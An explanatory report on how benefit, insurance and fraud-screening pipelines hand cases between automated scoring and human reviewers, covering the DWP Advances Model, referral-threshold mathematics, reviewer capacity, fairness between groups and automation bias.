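# Handoffs Between Automated and Human Steps in AI-Assisted Decisions

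## Automated steps, human steps and the handoffs between them

Organisations that decide large numbers of similar cases, such as benefit claims, loan applications or suspicious payments, often split the work between software and staff. A decision pipeline is the series of steps, automated and human, that takes a case from input to an effect on someone. A handoff is a point in the pipeline where a case, or the authority to decide it, passes between an automated step and a person.

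A person's outcome depends on these handoffs as well as on the software's accuracy. Two people with identical facts can get different answers if one case reaches an official with time to read it and the other never reaches an official. The setting that separates the two cases is often a single number that a manager or engineer can change quickly.

### One claim, from form to appeal

Universal Credit is a UK benefit for people of working age with little or no income. New claimants wait several weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they repay later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances.

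The pipeline starts with data entry, when the claimant fills in a form about income, savings and household. Other organisations can add information, and banks recently became one of these sources. According to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?*, on 26 October 2026 DWP issued its first notice requiring banks to check accounts that receive the benefit against set indicators. The scheme is still being tested, and a match only prompts staff to look further. But banks may report the balance of a joint account, which can include money belonging to someone who has never claimed, and a person later in the pipeline has to notice this.

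The next step is scoring, in which a model or rule set gives a case a number, often an estimated probability. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, DWP trained its Advances Model on past fraudulent requests, and since about 2022 the model has given a risk score to each person who asks for an advance. Requests that score above a threshold go to staff. A threshold is the value of a score, or the limit on an action, at which a case is handled differently. Setting it means choosing which errors to accept. A referral is when a case goes to a person instead of being settled by the automated step. If 1,000 people ask for an advance and 60 score above the threshold, the referral rate is 6 per cent.

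The reviewer is the person who receives a referred case. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public description of the tool, an employee looks at all the available and relevant information and then approves or declines the request. The employee does not see the risk rating or know that the model generated the referral. DWP also mixes control-group cases in with the high-risk ones to guard against bias in the reviewer, who might otherwise treat every case as a probable fraud. One form of that bias is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. If the control cases come from below the threshold, the practice is also a form of below-threshold sampling, in which people examine some cases that scored too low for referral to learn what the threshold misses.

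In many pipelines the reviewer sees a recommendation, and a decision that departs from it is an override. A DWP employee who approves a high-risk request departs from the model's warning without knowing there was one. A reviewer's usefulness depends partly on review capacity and the detection rate. Review capacity is the number of cases the available staff can examine properly in a given time, and the detection rate is the share of wrong or harmful cases put before them that they catch.

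An honest claimant may wait longer for money after a referral, even if the request is approved. A separate fairness assessment of DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* records that the department analyses the effect on how promptly it pays legitimate requests. If the reviewer refuses a request, the claimant can ask again. The refusal does not automatically end the underlying claim, because entitlement to Universal Credit is a separate decision. A claimant who disagrees with an entitlement decision must usually ask DWP to reconsider it before appealing to an independent tribunal.

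The same claimant may pass through several pipelines at once. In DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a model scans claimants' messages to their case managers and flags those that may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff answer them first. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that DWP is also testing machine learning to choose existing claims for review, with staff making the decisions. It cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that only 21 per cent of such reviews identify a payment error.

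### Five kinds of handoff

Referral is one of several ways to transfer a case or the authority over it. Two of the examples below, a fleet of robots and an AI agent, involve more than a score. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or making payments.

| Handoff | What happens | Example | If no person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral of selected cases | Software sends some cases to a person and lets the rest continue | A high-risk advance request goes to a benefits employee | The case waits |
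| Recommendation awaiting sign-off | Software proposes an outcome, and a person must approve it | An insurer's employee approves each health claim | Nothing takes effect |
| Monitoring with takeover | Software acts while a person watches and can step in | An operator watches warehouse robots on a dashboard | The software carries on |
| Delegation to a machine | A person gives software authority to act within limits | A finance manager lets an AI agent pay invoices below a set sum | The software acts up to its limits |
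| Appeal to a person | Someone affected asks a human to reconsider the outcome | A customer contests an automated loan refusal | The outcome stands |

The most important practical difference is in the last column. Baum and Laux (2026) base their classification on it in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call a person who must contribute before any decision can emerge a "gate", and a person who can redirect a process that would otherwise finish by itself a "switch". A slight change in design turns one into the other. On a well-known scale of automation from 2000, software at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and software at level 6 gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. The two rules are only one level apart, but the difference matters when staff can't read every proposal. Suppose software proposes to stop 500 payments in a day and staff have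 time to read 300 proposals. The other 200 wait under the approval rule, but under the veto rule 200 people lose a payment without anyone having read the proposal.

Takeover also depends on time. As Baum and Laux point out, a driver cannot correct an automatic emergency brake while it is braking, and a manager who reads yesterday's log can change only later decisions. The driver may be able to adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand, but that is closer to delegation, in which people use their judgement to set limits before any particular case arises.

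People who delegate decisions to an AI system usually require it to refer some cases back to a person. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its examples for banks and insurers include human approval for an agent's transactions above a certain value, and a list of actions that the agent may never take. The agent works alone until it reaches one of these limits, when the case returns to a person. Delegating a decision is also different from trusting the system that makes it. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay about more advanced systems, treats these as separate handoffs and notes that either can happen without the other.

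Appeal is the only one of the five that the affected person has to start. Claimants refused in error have a reason to appeal, if they know that a decision was made and have the energy to fight it, but claimants paid in error have no reason to. Anyone who relied only on appeals to find a pipeline's mistakes would therefore find almost only wrongful refusals.

### Why one model can produce different decisions

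Decision infrastructure is everything that makes a pipeline run: models, rules, thresholds, queues, screens, staff, permissions and records. Two benefit offices could license the same model, give a claim the same score of 0.62, and still decide it differently. The first office refers everything above 0.60, so a reviewer opens the claim, sees a red warning, has four minutes to decide, and declines it. The second refers only claims above 0.70, so it pays. Even if the second office lowered its threshold to 0.60, the outcomes could differ, because its reviewers might have half an hour and, like DWP's, be unable to see the score.

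Fieldwork in a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest supports the idea that decisions come from the whole arrangement. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, spent eight months there, attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people about four algorithms in daily use. They trace decisions to the interaction between the algorithm, staff discretion and the bureaucratic process, which includes resources, training and law. They found that an algorithm could help caseworkers exercise judgement if the bureaucratic process fully supported it, but that relying heavily on algorithms to serve the bureaucratic process could damage that judgement. The study covered only one agency, so it helps explain how two offices with the same model might reach different decisions but does not measure how much they differ.

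### When a machine takes over a person's function

So far, "handoff" has meant the transfer of a case from one step to another, which may happen thousands of times a day. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design* (2020), the information scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum use the word for the replacement of one type of component by another in performing a function, as when software takes over image labelling from people. "Redesign" is a clearer word for this, because it is a lasting change to the system. A single redesign can also create handoffs in the first sense, by adding a referral point that every later case has to pass through.

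Mulligan and Nissenbaum challenge the assumption that parts which do the same job are interchangeable. They argue that even when a new component is functionally equivalent to the old one, meaning that it performs the same task at least as well, the ethics and politics of the system may change, because different types of component work differently and connect differently to everything around them. To find such changes, their model examines five elements, as described in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024): the system's function, its components, the places where the components act on one another, how they do so, and the trigger for the change.

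Abdu and colleagues apply the model to the US census. The Census Bureau must keep individual answers confidential, and for earlier censuses its statisticians did this by swapping some records and suppressing others. For 2020 it adopted differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to the data in amounts governed by a parameter called epsilon. A small epsilon gives more privacy and less accuracy. On paper the function was the same as before, but a good deal else moved:

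- Many separate judgements by statisticians shrank to a few abstract ones, above all the value of epsilon and how to spread it across the data.
- Theoretical computer scientists gained influence over the design, while the knowledge of demographers and political advocates was no longer enough to engage with it confidently.
- The old methods worked only if the Bureau kept them secret. The new one could be public, so transparency became a value that people expected of the system.
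- The Bureau stopped publishing the population of census blocks, its smallest areas, exactly as counted. It also refused a request from the National Congress of American Indians to keep state-level figures for tribal areas free of noise.

The last of these is a decision about whose numbers have to be right, and it was made as part of a technical upgrade. The case, which is an interpretation of public documents, shows that "the same function, done better" was an incomplete description. It does not show that the old method was fairer.

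Responsibility can move in the same way. Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Through the Handoff Lens*, compare fully driverless cars, driver-assistance systems and connected cars. All three transport passengers, but each gives the human a different role, with different consequences for privacy, autonomy and responsibility. The same reasoning applies to benefits. Suppose a model now picks out doubtful requests, which an official used to do by hand. The function is the same, but "doubtful" now means "similar to past cases that the department recorded as fraud", and the official, who could have explained a choice, has been replaced by a model, the people who trained it and whoever set the threshold.

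### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents usually describe the human part of a pipeline with one of three labels. In the FSB's definitions, a human in the loop approves every decision the AI makes. A human on the loop intervenes periodically or only where necessary. A human in command decides how much autonomy the system has, sets its guardrails and manages its overall impact.

Other writers use the same words differently. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), "in the loop" combines three traditions. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback for further training. The meaning of "on the loop" also varies. One of the FSB's examples of it is a chatbot that alerts staff when it detects a frustrated customer, which is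 a referral because the software decides when to call a person. Baum and Laux apply the term to any human who can correct a process that runs without them, including an operator who decides when to step in. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reserves it for the supervision of low-risk systems, which specifies the stakes but not how human and automated steps are arranged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) omits "in command" and uses "over the loop" for a human who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

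Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems. In engineering, a control loop takes in information from sensors and sends instructions back to the machine, whereas a decision on a claim does not normally flow back to the sources of its data. Wilson and colleagues argue that the metaphor lets a vendor or agency suggest safety without saying who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene or whether intervening has any effect. Baum and Laux would keep the labels but define them by cause and effect, so that "in the loop" means no decision can be made without the person. Their version is more useful because it gives auditors at least one thing they can check. But they accept that, under this definition, someone who approves everything without thinking is fully in the loop while providing no oversight.

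Each label leaves out different details. "In the loop" does not specify how long the person has for each case, what is on the screen, or whether they can realistically say no. "On the loop" does not specify what draws the person's attention or whether stepping in can still save the current case. "In command" does not cover individual cases, and the person in command may learn of a harm only when it appears in the totals.

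A label also needs a stated scope. DWP describes its ultimate safeguard as a human making the decision in every case, with no automated decision-making by the model. That is a fair description of what happens once an advance request is referred, and the employee is in the loop at that step. But the model and its threshold determine which requests are referred, and the employee has no say in that. Whoever can change the threshold is in command of it, and none of the three labels identifies that person.

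## How a threshold divides cases between machine and people

Whoever sets the threshold in a pipeline like DWP's has to decide how risky a case must look before it is worth a person's time to review. There is a simple rule for this, and engineers have known a version of it since the 1950s. The rule requires scores that accurately reflect risk, and it fails when the number of referrals affects how well people review them.

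### Calibration

Here, a harmful case is one the organisation would want to stop, such as a fraudulent claim. A score is calibrated if it matches how often harm occurs, so about 20 per cent of the cases scoring 0.20 are harmful. If only 10 per cent are, the model overstates the risk at that score, and a manager who reads 0.20 as a one-in-five chance will send staff too many cases.

A calibrated model can still be useless for routing. If 5.1 per cent of all cases are harmful, a model that scores every case at 0.051 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate one case from another. For routing, the model also has to give risky cases higher scores than safe ones.

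A team that always reviews the 1,000 highest-scoring cases needs the score only to rank cases correctly. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that a score that ranks cases by expected loss is enough to build the best rule. If the team instead weighs the score against a cost, the score itself must be accurate, though only near the threshold. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

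Errors in the probabilities matter near the cut-off. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the standard rule for rejecting uncertain cases no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong. It reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class of image content.

With large language models, the score may be a count of how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, rather than a probability. This signal is common, but a model can repeat a wrong answer. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the accuracy at each confidence level as unknown and estimate it from experts' corrections while the system runs.

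### The referral rule

Suppose a case is harmful with probability p, and a harmful case that gets through costs L. A review costs r, and reviewers catch a share d of the harmful cases they see.

Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the organisation pays r for certain and still loses L if the case is harmful and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − d). Referral is cheaper when

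r + p(1 − d)L < pL,

which simplifies to

**p > r/(dL).**

A review is worth doing when the harm it is expected to prevent, pdL, exceeds its cost. If a review costs £9, a missed harm costs £200 (L) and reviewers catch 90 per cent of harms (d), the threshold for p, the probability of harm, is 9/(0.9 × 200), or 0.05. If reviewers caught only 60 per cent, the threshold would rise to 0.075, because each review would prevent less harm.

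The size of the loss matters just as much. For a £2,000 payment, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.005, so a single threshold for payments of all sizes is hard to justify. In *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, Sarker (2026) accounts for this in routing by multiplying a decision's possible impact by the lack of confidence in it. The only test of this approach so far used synthetic data.

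One can also work backwards from a threshold to the values behind it. A manager who refers every case above 0.10, to reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the harms in those cases, is acting as if a review cost 9 per cent as much as a missed harm, even if the manager never worked out that figure.

### What the rule leaves out

The largest omission is wrongful refusal. Reviewers sometimes refuse harmless cases, which the formula treats as costless. If they wrongly refuse a share f of the harmless cases they see, and each wrongful refusal costs W, referral is worthwhile only when

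p > (r + fW)/(dL + fW).

In the earlier example of the £9 review, if reviewers wrongly refuse 5 per cent of honest claimants at a cost of £200 each, the threshold doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. In practice L tends to fall on the organisation and W on the claimant, so an organisation that counts only its own losses will set W at zero and refer too many people. The calculation should also include the cost of delay to an honest claimant, most simply as part of r.

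The rule also treats each case as independent of the last. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that a record of recent errors improved predictions of later ones in two datasets of AI agents at work. A case that follows an error may therefore need review at a lower score. Their model also penalizes each transfer of control, which discourages passing work back and forth.

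The formula also uses one detection rate for every case, and it sets a fixed price for reviewer time with no limit on how much the organisation can buy. These two simplifications matter more for what follows than the earlier ones.

### Chow's reject rule

An early form of the rule comes from research on machines that recognise characters. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rejection rule and how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more.

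Chow's rule is usually stated with a penalty of 1 for an error and c for a rejection, where c is less than 0.5. The machine gives its most likely answer if the probability of that answer is above 1 − c, and otherwise rejects the case. With c at 0.2, the machine answers a yes-or-no question "no" if the probability of "yes" is below 0.2, answers "yes" if it is above 0.8, and rejects everything in between. The referral threshold r/(dL) is the lower of these two cut-offs, adjusted for reviewers who miss things. If they miss nothing and L is 1, it equals c.

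Many organisations would struggle to assign a cost to a rejection. Franc and colleagues compare the approach that requires this cost with two alternatives. An organisation can set a maximum error rate for the cases the machine keeps and reject as few as possible, or it can fix the share of cases the machine must handle and minimise the errors among them. They prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, with a single cut-off on expected loss.

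An outside observer therefore cannot tell from a threshold of 0.10 alone whether it came from a judgement about harm, an error target or the number of people on shift. Staffing limits are an old complication. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes that Chow's 1957 paper solved the problem with a cap on rejections, although later researchers mostly studied the version with a fixed penalty for each rejection.

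The optimal rule may also need random selection. If 50 cases tie at the threshold and staff have time for 20, Franc and colleagues' solution is to choose the 20 at random. This hardly matters when the cases are smudged letters, but with benefit claims it means that chance decides which of two people with the same score gets a review.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, whoever receives the case and whatever they do with it. But a reviewer may judge some cases better than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which designers train a model to reduce the errors of the whole system, including the person's. The paper proves that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

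Their example is a model that detects melanoma. It is unreliable on tumours without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the rule for when all errors count equally and deferring carries no extra penalty. The model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer, so low confidence alone is a poor reason to refer a case. At 70 per cent confidence, the model should keep a case if the expert would get 65 per cent of such cases right, but at 95 per cent confidence it should hand the case over if the expert would get 98 per cent right.

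They also argue against training the model first and adding the referral rule afterwards. In their example, the expert is perfect on a majority group, and the model is too simple to fit both groups well. If the model is trained alone, it compromises between the groups and does badly on both, whereas training it together with the referral rule lets it specialise in the minority and leave the majority to the expert.

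In the referral rule, d now varies from case to case. Suppose two benefit claims both score 0.15, with the same costs as before and no wrongful refusals. One depends on a payslip that the reviewer can check with an employer, so d is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.05. The other rests on a skilful forgery that reviewers spot only 20 per cent of the time, so d is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.225. The rule would refer the first claim and pay the second. The arithmetic is correct, but this result is a better reason to improve document checks than to pay forged claims.

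The practical obstacle is that designers need data on what reviewers decide in many kinds of case and whether those decisions were right. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate, and Mozannar and Sontag relied heavily on synthetic experts. Their results support the principle but do not measure what a benefits office would gain from it.

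### When review time is limited

When high scores in the morning send more cases to review, a benefits office cannot add a thousand minutes of experienced reviewers' time at noon. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states this limit as an inequality in which the number of cases needing review, multiplied by the time each one needs, must not exceed the reviewer time available. If it does, cases wait or reviewers hurry.

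An invented example shows what hurrying does to the choice of threshold. A pipeline handles 10,000 cases a day, of which 510 are harmful.

| Score | Cases | Harmful cases | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Over 0.30 | 400 | 240 | 60% |

Reviewers have a total of 4,000 minutes a day and divide them equally among the cases they receive. The detection rates below are assumptions. They fall as time per case falls, in line with evidence such as the finding that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more.

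| Threshold | Cases referred | Minutes per case | Harmful cases referred | Detection rate | Caught | Missed by reviewers | Never referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 2 | 430 | 70% | 301 | 129 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 4 | 360 | 90% | 324 | 36 | 150 |
| 0.30 | 400 | 10 | 240 | 95% | 228 | 12 | 270 |

With a threshold of 0.05, reviewers see the most cases but catch 23 fewer harmful ones than at 0.10. They see another 70 harmful cases and catch 49 of them, but because each review is shorter, they miss 72 riskier cases that they would have caught at 0.10. To do better than at 0.10, they would need to catch more than about 75 per cent of the harmful cases in two-minute reviews. At 0.30, reviews are excellent, but 270 harmful cases never reach a reviewer.

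Honest people also do worse under the lower threshold. At 0.05, reviewers open 1,570 harmless cases, compared with 640 at 0.10. If they wrongly refused 5 per cent of these cases at both thresholds, they would refuse about 79 instead of 32. Hurried reviewers might well make more of these mistakes too.

Doubling the staff would provide 8,000 minutes, so reviewers could give four minutes to each of the 2,000 cases above 0.05 and catch 387 harmful ones. Keeping the threshold at 0.10 and spending eight minutes on each case would catch at most 342, if detection never exceeds 95 per cent. The better threshold is now 0.05, even though the model and its scores are unchanged. Because the best threshold depends on staffing and time per case, whoever sets it has to set those as well and know what detection rate they produce.

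Giving every case the same review time is a choice. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that the chance of missing an error falls quickly in the first minutes of review, then levels off at a minimum that further checking cannot reduce. If the chance of catching an error is 70 per cent at two minutes and can never exceed 95 per cent, a curve of this shape gives 88 per cent at four minutes and almost 95 per cent at ten, close to the figures in the table.

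On that curve, reviewers using a threshold of 0.05 would catch about 335 harmful cases if they spent about 4.1 minutes on each case above 0.30, 2.5 minutes on each from 0.10 to 0.30, and just under a minute on each of the rest. Equal four-minute reviews at a threshold of 0.10 would catch about 318. The poor result at 0.05 therefore comes largely from dividing time evenly among cases. However, a review of under a minute may not be long enough to be useful. Reviewers who cannot see the score, like DWP's, could divide their time this way only if the queue set the time for each case.

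### Pricing a scarce reviewer

Several papers from 2026 build limited capacity into the rule. In Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, each person or model must handle a fixed share of the work, such as 10 per cent for a hospital's human expert. Before comparing their expected performance on a case, the best policy subtracts a "shadow price" from each one's, which is the value of the other work that the slot could have gone to. With one person and one model, the person gets the cases where they have the greatest advantage over the model, until their share is filled. The r in the referral rule then stands for the value of the most useful review that staff have to give up, which may be far more than their wages for those minutes.

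The cost of reviewer time rises as the queue grows, because each minute spent on one case delays everyone behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a threshold equal to this cost divided by the effectiveness of review and the loss from an error, which is almost the same form as r/(dL), so a longer queue raises the threshold. In their numerical example, the threshold rises from about 0.11 to 0.33 when risky work becomes more common. Reviewers then leave more work unchecked just when more needs checking, even if they are not lazy or biased. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the parameters themselves, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its size in any workplace.

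Saketos and colleagues similarly find that, for a language model that can pass questions to experts, the best threshold depends on the backlog and on how much of the planning period is left. In their tests on medical questions, a method that took account of the queue had no advantage when experts kept up with the referrals, but a large one when they fell behind. Their experts are always right, however, so the tests leave out the human error that decided the 10,000-case example. A threshold that follows the queue also treats identical cases differently on busy and quiet days, which may be acceptable for exam questions but is much harder to defend to someone whose benefit was at stake.

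The same paper addresses a problem the tables don't show, which is that nobody finds out whether the model's answer was right when the system accepts it. A few lucky results can make the model look reliable at some confidence level, and the system then stops referring those cases and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm starts from a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and refers more cases until it has enough expert answers. A real organisation with a threshold of 0.10 would not know about the 150 harmful cases below it unless it sampled cases below the threshold or learned of them some other way.

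Reviewers' performance also changes during the day. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a system that counts the cases it has given to a person and adjusts for their likely fatigue. It was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance, at every division of work between human and machine that they report. But the reviewers were simulated. Their accuracy rose during a warm-up period and then fell along a programmed curve, so the result applies to real reviewers only if their fatigue is about as predictable.

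Staffing for an average day is risky too. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) measured the share of transactions that an automated policy sent for review in repeated runs on three datasets. In one dataset, the share averaged 24.1 per cent but exceeded an illustrative limit of 30 per cent in 8.8 per cent of periods. In another, it averaged 46 per cent and exceeded a limit of 50 per cent in about four periods out of ten, and in the worst periods the policy sent every transaction to a person. A team staffed for the average would have had to hurry or fall behind in those periods, and the detection rate measured on ordinary days might no longer have applied.

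### Approve, refer or refuse

With one threshold, the machine can either let a case through or refer it to a person. Many designs add a second threshold, above which the machine refuses the case itself. Madras and colleagues describe the general form, in which software decides one way below the lower threshold, decides the other way above the upper one, and passes the cases in between to a person. DWP's Advances Model has no upper threshold, and even its highest score only leads to a referral.

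The upper threshold follows from the same reasoning as the lower one. An automatic refusal costs W whenever the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. This is less than the expected cost of a referral when

p > ((1 − f)W − r)/((1 − f)W + (1 − d)L).

If a review costs £9 and either kind of error costs £200, perfect reviewers should receive every case with a probability of harm between 0.045 and 0.955. This is Chow's rule again, with c at 0.045. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of harmful cases and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of harmless ones should receive only the cases between 0.10 and 0.86. Because the upper limit falls, an organisation could use its own staff's mistakes to justify refusing more people automatically, when it might be better to train the staff or give them more time.

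The result is very sensitive to W. If losing the payment would leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, a wrongful refusal might cost £2,000 instead of £200. The middle then runs from 0.39 to 0.98, so the machine refuses almost nobody, and far fewer people go to reviewers who might refuse them by mistake. Someone has to choose W, and the model's accuracy has no bearing on what it should be. For when nobody can agree on the costs, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that sets two limits on how many cases the software may reject. This avoids putting a figure on the errors, although the limits still favour some errors over others.

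Automatic refusal can look good in a daily report. Suppose the pipeline with 10,000 cases refused all 400 that scored above 0.30, and reviewers spent four minutes on each of the 600 that scored from 0.10 to 0.30. It would stop 348 harmful cases instead of 324 and use only 2,400 of the 4,000 minutes. But it would also refuse 160 harmless cases without anyone reading them, whereas reviewers with a 5 per cent rate of wrongful refusal would have refused eight of those.

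### Unequal errors between groups

A threshold can also treat groups differently when a model is calibrated for one group but not another, or when it scores one group too low and another too high. For example, groups A and B might each have 1,000 people, with 10 per cent of the claims in each group being harmful. If the model scores everyone in group A at 0.08 and everyone in group B at 0.12, the average score is 0.10. This matches the overall rate of harm, so checking only the average would not reveal the errors.

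With a threshold of 0.10, everyone in group B goes to a reviewer but nobody in group A does, so all 100 of group A's harmful claims get through. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of harmful claims and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of honest ones, they stop 90 harmful claims in group B, but they also keep 900 honest people waiting and refuse 45 of them.

The harm depends on where the threshold is set. At 0.05 both groups would go to review, and at 0.15 neither would. A manager who moved the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 to catch more fraud would create the whole disparity without changing the model.

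Calibrating the model separately for each group would fix the problem in this example, but it would not equalise errors in general. Equalised odds, another common standard of fairness, requires the rates of false alarms and missed cases to be the same in every group. Madras and colleagues cite proofs that a system cannot meet this standard and be calibrated for each group, except in trivial cases. Where harm actually occurs more often in some groups than in others, someone has to decide whether calibration or equalised odds matters more.

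Reviewers can increase the inequality or reduce it. If they are biased against a group, sending them more cases from that group increases it, and Madras and colleagues argue that a less biased model should then defer less often for that group. Their experiments included a highly biased decision-maker and one who was inconsistent across groups, and learning to defer improved accuracy, fairness or both. These decision-makers were simulated and the researchers knew the correct answers, whereas a real agency would first have to measure its reviewers' bias.

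Ordinary review records would be of little help to the agency. In the example, reviewers would see only claims from group B, where 10 per cent of those scored at 0.12 prove harmful. The agency could discover that the model overstates the risk for group B. To discover that it understates the risk for group A, the agency would have to sample claims below the threshold in each group separately, because no claims from group A would otherwise be reviewed.

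## How well people review what a machine refers to them

The referral rule reduces everything a reviewer does to a detection rate, and the examples so far simply assumed one. The real rate depends heavily on working conditions. Suppose a model wrongly marks an honest benefit claim as fraud. The employee who receives it needs five things to put the mistake right:

- Time. In one minute, the employee can read the summary but not the bank statements that disprove it.
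- Independent information. If the screen shows only the data that went into the model, the employee has nothing to check a wrong income figure against.
- Competence. Someone who has never assessed a claim without the model may take irregular wages for a sign of fraud.
- Authority. An employee who spots the mistake but cannot release the payment can only pass the claim on.
- No penalty for disagreeing. If a manager questions every override but never an agreement, agreeing is the safer choice.

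A review can fail because one of these conditions is missing, even when the others are met. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that build, defend and test software, lists similar conditions and gives something an organisation can measure for each. For competence, this is the share of planted errors that a reviewer catches without the machine's help.

### Seconds per claim

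The clearest example of reviewers having too little time comes from a dispute over Cigna, a large US health insurer. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) drew on internal documents and former executives to report that company doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. The process is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

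According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica reported that Cigna doctors used this method to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Courthouse News repeats ProPublica's figure that a single doctor denied as many as 60,000 requests in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same pace. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are right, the doctors were signing denials without reviewing them.

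These are journalists' findings, and no court has yet decided whether they are correct. Patients sued in 2023, alleging that Cigna falsely promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. A judge let some claims proceed and dismissed those of three plaintiffs whose cases, according to Cigna, had not gone through the algorithm. A judge at that stage decides only whether a claim is plausible, as Courthouse News explains. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). An August filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November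 2027.

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), another account from the company, describes how careful review can be penalized. Debby Day, a company doctor, caught mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong body part or disease. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected it, which prevented an almost certain denial. She says that managers, who tracked doctors' time by the minute, warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal. This is one former employee's account, and it concerns nurses' mistakes, not software's. But the same thing could happen to anyone who reviews a machine's output against a speed target, because finding errors takes time and makes the reviewer look slower.

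The evidence on patent examiners is less dramatic but more systematic. They search less and grant more patents when they have less time, and *Flow-by-Flow* adds that the patents they grant under this pressure are also less valid on average. Time pressure may also make people defer more to software, but this is less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, finds conflicting results in earlier research and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

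### Following wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines in a short review of the research. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, as when an employee refuses an honest claim because the model flagged it. An error of omission is missing a problem that the model did not flag, such as a forged payslip.

Researchers can measure errors of commission by recording a person's own answer, showing them wrong advice, and counting how often a right answer becomes a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this method. Without the initial answer, researchers can't tell whether the advice misled the person or the person would have been wrong anyway.

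Wrong AI suggestions can make reviewers much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion in 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers. The drop was smaller among very experienced readers, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, but they still got more than half of these ratings wrong.

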